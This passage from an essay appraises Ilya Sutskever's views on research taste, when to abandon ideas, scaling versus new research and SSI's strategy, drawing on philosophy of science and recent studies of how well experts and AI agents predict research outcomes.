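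Lakatos's standard has a well-known gap, because a degenerating programme can recover. In the 1970s Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme that explained group differences in IQ by people's environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend argued that if scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will sometimes abandon good ones, but if they needn't, the standard is hard to distinguish from "anything goes". Lakatos replied that his job was to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists, who could carry on with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record. Sutskever didn't mention even this modest requirement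 in his answer.

Sutskever has changed his mind about at least one research direction, self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other, often with copies of themselves. He told Patel that it had interested him because it could create models using only computing power, which would be valuable if data were about to run out. He now thinks the older form is "too narrow" because it develops only skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. But he added that self-play is now used in a different form, for example in debate and prover–verifier training, where one model has an incentive to find mistakes in another's work.

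This looks like a sensible revision. He kept his general reason for liking competition between AI systems but gave up one version of it. We can't learn much from this about how he responds to failed experiments, though, because he attributed the change to a general limitation of the method and mentioned no result that persuaded him. The revision also shows how flexible a conviction like "something like this has to work" can be, since almost any later success with competing models could count as something like self-play.

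### How well researchers judge ideas in advance

The result of the Bayesian example depends on the starting belief. A researcher who feels 90% sure of an idea, but whose ideas of that kind work out only 60% of the time, will put the chance that it is right at 57% after three failures, when it is really 18%. So it matters how well researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them, and recent measurements suggest they are not very good at it.

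Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave people and AI models descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two ways to get round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which did better on most of a set of at least three benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, pairing ideas only from the same paper so that both had gone through the same tests.

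For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs in a field they knew, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Counting just the best performer on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised accuracy only to 60.0%. The experts didn't agree with each other much either. An individual matched the majority vote 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their majority about 69% of the time.

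A version of the language model GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, did better than the experts. It was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs, compared with their 48.9%, but the difference is only seven pairs, so the experts' disadvantage is uncertain. The trained model was also right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs, which is much firmer evidence that this kind of judgement can be learned. Models without the special training did little better than chance. On 33 pairs from unpublished research, where the model could not have seen the answers, the trained system scored 63.6%, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

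The system learned from far more outcomes than any person sees in a career, which fits Olah's view that taste develops slowly because feedback is scarce. It also learned best from the results alone. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell from 77% to about 48%, apparently because the reasoning it learned from was poor. Perhaps people with good taste also know more than they can explain. If so, the vagueness of Sutskever's account would not count against his judgment, though it would still make his judgment harder for others to check.

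Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared expert ratings of ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written by either a human expert or an AI system. The researchers spent an average of about 103 hours each implementing their idea and writing a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from. Reviewers had separately scored the same ideas as proposals.

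| Ideas | Effectiveness, before → after | Correlation | Overall score, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (19) | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 |
| AI (24) | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI system's ideas looked better as proposals but lost that advantage in practice. More important for the question of taste, reviewers' guesses about the effectiveness of individual human ideas had practically no relation to the results, even though their average guess was almost exactly right. One reason was that reviewers of proposals often assumed the experiments would succeed and judged how interesting that would be.

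Nineteen ideas are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the result for human ideas is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. All the ideas were also for new ways of prompting language models, a narrow kind of research. More importantly for Sutskever's account, Si and colleagues did not let the researchers make substantial changes to the method. This was necessary for a fair comparison, but the study therefore tested ideas more or less as first written, whereas a researcher who strongly believed in an idea would have adjusted it for months.

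Sutskever has thought about a few large questions for many years, while the experts in these studies spent minutes on other people's modest proposals, so neither study tests judgment much like his. He might predict far better than they did. But the results still give researchers reason to start with less confidence than they feel, and anyone who claims to start at 0.9 should be able to point to a record of earlier predictions.

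### The missing failures

Sutskever has no such public record, so Olah's warning about survivorship bias applies more strongly to him. A hundred researchers might each be certain of an unpopular idea and keep going through years of bad results, though only twenty of them are right. Those twenty later say in interviews, truthfully, that belief sustained them. The other eighty believed just as strongly, but nobody interviews them. Strong belief therefore doesn't distinguish the right ideas from the wrong ones. It may still be necessary for success, because a researcher who gives up after the first failure will miss a good idea whose first run had a bug. Measuring how much it helps would require recording researchers' convictions in advance and following all of them, including the ones that came to nothing.

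A related objection is that no result could overturn a top-down belief. Sutskever's phrase "things have to be this way" sounds close to complete certainty, and under Bayes' rule someone who is completely certain stays certain after any number of failures. But he was describing when to keep debugging, and did not say that researchers should ignore data for ever. He warned against trusting the data "all the time", and described SSI's own ideas as things to investigate. This still leaves open how much evidence would be enough to overturn a belief.

 

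### Rules for stopping

Sutskever proposed no stopping rules. The ones below are inferences from his account and from the arguments above.

Before the first run, the researcher can write down how likely the idea is to be right and what results would lower that estimate. This makes it harder to change what "something like this" means after each failure. But a fixed threshold shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether to continue. In Kanke's study of AI research agents, four experiments tested the same hypothesis, and reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three passed their preset threshold of a 5-percentage-point difference, while the fourth missed because its threshold was 8 points.

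A researcher should check that the code reproduces a known result before using it to test a new idea. After that, a failure is much stronger evidence against the idea. Further failures should count as separate evidence only if they could have had different causes, for example because someone else rewrote the code or the test used a different kind of data.

Each explanation for a failure should predict something besides that failure. If bad starting weights are to blame, for example, better ones should help deep networks more than shallow ones. A researcher has good reason to continue if such predictions keep proving correct. After several explanations without a successful prediction, they should at least stop assuming the idea has to work, even if they keep a smaller version of the project going.

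How far belief should fall before a researcher stops depends on what is at stake. A researcher whose belief is 0.18 can reasonably carry on if success would be worth more than about six times the time and money required and they have no better project. An investor who backs many such projects can accept those odds more easily than a doctoral student with one thesis to write.

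## What the account implies for AI research strategy

Sutskever thinks AI companies should shift spending from scaling up methods that already work to new ideas that may fail. He told Patel that roughly 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tried one thing after another and looked for interesting results, and roughly 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers".

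### Why research needs taste more than scaling does

The results of scaling are fairly predictable because a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, roughly follows a power law:

L = aC^(−b)

In the scaling law L = aC^(−b), L is the loss, C is the amount of computing used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by 11%, and a hundred times as much lowers it by 21%. A company can therefore estimate how much a large model will lower the loss before paying to train it. But each further reduction of 11% takes ten times as much computing as the one before, and the text available for pre-training will eventually run out. Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything.

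Nobody has a curve like this for an untested idea, so someone has to choose which ideas to test. Taste matters most in this choice when tests are expensive and a company can run only a few. Suppose that 5% of plausible ideas work and that a company can afford to test ten. If it picks at random, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one that works. If the person choosing has enough taste to double the success rate, the chance rises to 65%. A company that can test a hundred ideas has a 99% chance even if it picks at random.

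Sutskever thinks testing ideas takes fairly little compute. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, and he said that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. He thinks the field lacks ideas. He said that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", that everyone started doing the same thing, and that there are now more companies than ideas. This argument supports his case for research more than his case for taste, because a company that can test ideas with little compute has less need to choose them well.

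Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only after people had validated it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed. Small tests can eliminate many bad ideas, but they don't show which of the remaining ideas will keep working at larger scale. Finding out takes a lot of computing power, so taste probably matters most in choosing which of them to scale up.

The periods are only approximate. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, in the middle of the age of scaling. Scaling was also a risky research direction before anyone knew it would work. When Patel interviewed him in 2023, Sutskever recalled that in 2015 he wanted to make the biggest possible bet on deep learning without a specific idea of how far it would go. He was making aggressive predictions at the time, but said that maybe he believed them "only 50% on the inside". If he remembers correctly,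 he made one of the most successful bets in the field while far from certain that it would work.

### The claim that models generalise badly

Sutskever expects scaling to fall short mainly because models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases unlike the examples. Patel divided this into two problems, that models need far more data than people do, and that they are harder to teach than people even when data is plentiful, because a person can pick up a mentor's way of thinking without a score for every step.

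Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, only more so. He also suspects that companies design some of their training with benchmarks in mind, which would make the models' scores overstate their usefulness. He illustrated the gap between scores and usefulness with a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

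These are everyday observations, not measurements, and fair comparisons with people are hard to make. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours of practice, but has already spent many years seeing and moving around. Sutskever allowed for this by turning to mathematics and programming, for which evolution can't have prepared anyone. He takes people's ability to learn as proof that a better method exists. But he also said that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which might make the method much harder to copy.

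If Sutskever is right, companies that add more of the usual training will fix one weakness at a time without removing the cause. He predicted that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out". He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

### "New ideas are overrated"

In Patel's 2023 interview, Sutskever said that coming up with whole new ideas was a modest part of his work and that the main activity was understanding, such as working out why a network had behaved unexpectedly and which experiment to run next. He described the ImageNet result as "a new understanding of very old things". One chapter of the interview has the heading "New ideas are overrated", which overstates his view and makes it seem the opposite of what he said two years later.

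That fits his later account quite well, since deciding which old idea to revisit also takes taste. His emphasis did change. In 2023 he expected the existing approach to go "really, really far" and said there was still plenty of data. But he already thought that the data would run out one day, and that this exact approach probably wouldn't be the final form of human-level AI.

Patel also asked how much later the deep learning revolution would have come if Sutskever, Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed about a year, and a modest number of years at most, because cheaper and faster processors would have let other people find the same thing by tinkering. By this estimate, even the best research taste mostly makes discoveries happen sooner. A year's lead can be worth far more to a company than to the field as a whole.

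### SSI's bet

SSI is the clearest example of a company built on this view. When Sutskever spoke to Patel in November 2025, SSI had raised $3 billion, far less than its main competitors. He argued that the gap in research funding was smaller than it looked, because other companies spend heavily on inference (running finished models for customers), sales staff and product features, and divide their research among many projects. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that it depends on what you do with the money. SSI can succeed with less computing power only if it chooses its experiments much better.

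Investors have since reduced that handicap. NVIDIA did not disclose how much it invested in SSI in July 2026, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at about $8 billion and its staff at roughly 50, or about $160 million per employee. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives a valuation of $32 billion. SSI was already raising money at that valuation when Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever refused, and his co-founder Gross left for Meta.

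Sutskever said in 2025 that SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas. He later said in the announcement of the NVIDIA deal that the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The two statements are consistent, since a research company that finds something good will want to scale it up. But the deal is weak evidence that SSI has found something good. NVIDIA saw the research, which almost no other outsider has, but it also makes the hardware SSI will use, and Globes wrote that it would probably recover its investment through processor sales. NVIDIA had also been an investor since 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

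In late August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first language model by early the following week, but it did not. According to FutureSearch (2026), SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 14 November, 29 months after its founding. FutureSearch gave it an 8% chance of showing anything before the end of the year. The descriptions of the model's design that circulated in August were speculation.

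Secrecy has a commercial purpose. Sutskever expects that when one company builds a much better learner, the others will at least find out that it is possible and try to work out how. Publishing the method would spare them that work. He also likes being able to avoid what he called the "rat race" of the market. But secrecy removes most of the outside criticism that could reveal a mistaken conviction, and a company that sells nothing gets no feedback from customers either. Sutskever told Patel that he now put more weight on showing AI to the public early and that this might change SSI's plans, but a year later they had not visibly changed.

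### Objections

Sutskever has given no public evidence that his direction works, and he declined to describe it to Patel. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary published on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, observed that little was known about SSI beyond the money it had raised. Sutskever may be right that current methods have a weakness without knowing how to correct it.

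His view also suits his company, SSI, which would have had little hope against competitors with much more computing power if computing power decided everything. He was more optimistic about scaling in 2023, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI, which was scaling faster than anyone. This is a reason for caution, but he also expressed doubts that year that did nothing for OpenAI's interests, so he probably didn't adopt them to raise money.

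The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso has objected that researchers do better by building on what works. Sutskever's career partly supports this, since AlexNet combined ideas that had existed for decades. But choosing which parts of a working method to keep also takes taste. The objection is strongest against a company that abandons nearly everything in the current recipe, and outsiders don't know whether SSI is doing that.

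### The evidence since 2025

Current methods have not stalled so far, and recent results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with Sutskever's view. In late November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. OpenAI published AI solutions to two major open problems in optimisation the same month. We would not expect a student who had only memorised known techniques to solve such problems, so the comparison with the over-trained programmer now looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics.

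The claim about generalisation could still be true. Sutskever granted that models already beat the average person at mathematics and programming, but he complained about how much training they need and how unreliable they are elsewhere. Computers can check mathematical proofs, so mathematics is unusually well suited to training by trial and error. But if models that learn inefficiently can prove the Riemann hypothesis, their inefficiency matters less in practice than he suggested.

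Other experienced researchers have reached a similar conclusion. Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", has co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. His agreement makes Sutskever's view less eccentric, though Oak Lab also has a commercial interest in it.

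Sutskever gave no date by which current methods should stall, and he said companies could earn enormous revenue even after a stall, so commercial success wouldn't prove him wrong. If pre-training loss fell faster than the known curve predicts, that would count against an early stall but wouldn't clearly favour scaling, because somebody would probably have improved the training recipe as well as scaling it up. Sutskever also warned Patel in 2023 that the link between predicting the next word and reasoning is complicated. A model built with current methods that learned an unfamiliar job from as little experience as a person needs would be much stronger evidence against him.

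### Whether machines can supply taste

Some forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that companies will run huge numbers of artificial researchers. Patel asked Sutskever about running a million copies of him on a server, and Sutskever doubted that they would add much. The earlier example shows why. Ten researchers who choose ideas independently, each with a 10% chance of success, have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 10% for ten copies who all choose the same idea. Copies could agree to divide the ideas among themselves, and they would certainly do more debugging. But they would share the same blind spots, so if one copy wrongly thought a feature of the brain was fundamental, the others would too.

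Sutskever blames pre-training for the similarity of current models, since companies train them on much the same data. He suggests that competition between agents might make them more varied, because an agent that can see what the others are working on has a reason to try something else.

Kanke tested the judgment of current research agents more directly. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing, with their code. Working alone or as a team of separate instances, each model proposed five small experiments per paper, predicted whether each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them by how much they deserved to be run. Another AI agent then tried to run every experiment, regardless of rank, with at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Three AI models judged the results.

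The agents proposed 415 experiments, and 194 of them were sound, valuable and new by the judges' standards. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About two thirds of the experiments built directly on the paper, and 5% opened a new direction. The agents tended to have the same ideas. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team.

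The agents' rankings were less impressive than their proposals. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was the favourite more often than the experiment the agent had written first. The agents' predictions were also not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that hadn't done the preparation. Teams cost about $24 per set of five experiments, compared with $15 for a single agent, and didn't clearly propose better ones.

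Human judges might have valued different experiments, and small follow-ups to a recent paper are a weak test of judgment over several years. Still, the study suggests that agents can now produce worthwhile experiments faster than they can tell which are best. This may not matter much for experiments that are quick and need little computing power, since a company can run them all, but it matters more when an idea needs months of work or a very large computer.

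In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals from six language models. They then compared these proposals with papers that people in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

To compare ideas, Zhong and colleagues divided each one into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. An AI model judged which parts of each human paper had a match among the most similar proposals. They weighted each match by −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that have a match on that part among other human papers, so rarer matches counted for more. For example, if 80% match on the type of contribution and 5% on the research plan, the weights are about 0.3 and 4.3.

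By this measure, the human papers matched one another only about 12% of the time. The AI proposals matched the human papers about 2% of the time, or about 18% of the human level. They often addressed the same problems as the human papers but seldom proposed the same approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

A low score on this test doesn't necessarily indicate bad taste by Sutskever's standards. Zhong and colleagues measure agreement with a research community, whereas Sutskever values convictions that the community may not share. If someone had run the same test on computer vision in 2011, a proposal to train a very large neural network would probably have matched few of the next year's papers.

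Zhong and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by asking experts to rate proposals without knowing who wrote them. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper received the worst ratings, which suggests most were simply weaker. But the experts rated proposals, not results, and such ratings have predicted results poorly in other studies. Rare exceptions also barely affect an average. If one proposal in ten thousand were as good as AlexNet, the collection would contain about nine, but they would be hard to find.

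In 2023 Sutskever expected that researchers would one day be able to get fruitful ideas by asking a descendant of ChatGPT. Kanke's results suggest that researchers can already do this for small experiments. Wen and colleagues' trained model predicted published results better than chance, which suggests that machines can also learn some of the judgment needed to choose between ideas. Neither study tested whether an agent can recognise a good idea that most researchers would reject. A test would require asking agents for such ideas, recording how confident they were, and funding the work long enough to see which ideas succeeded.
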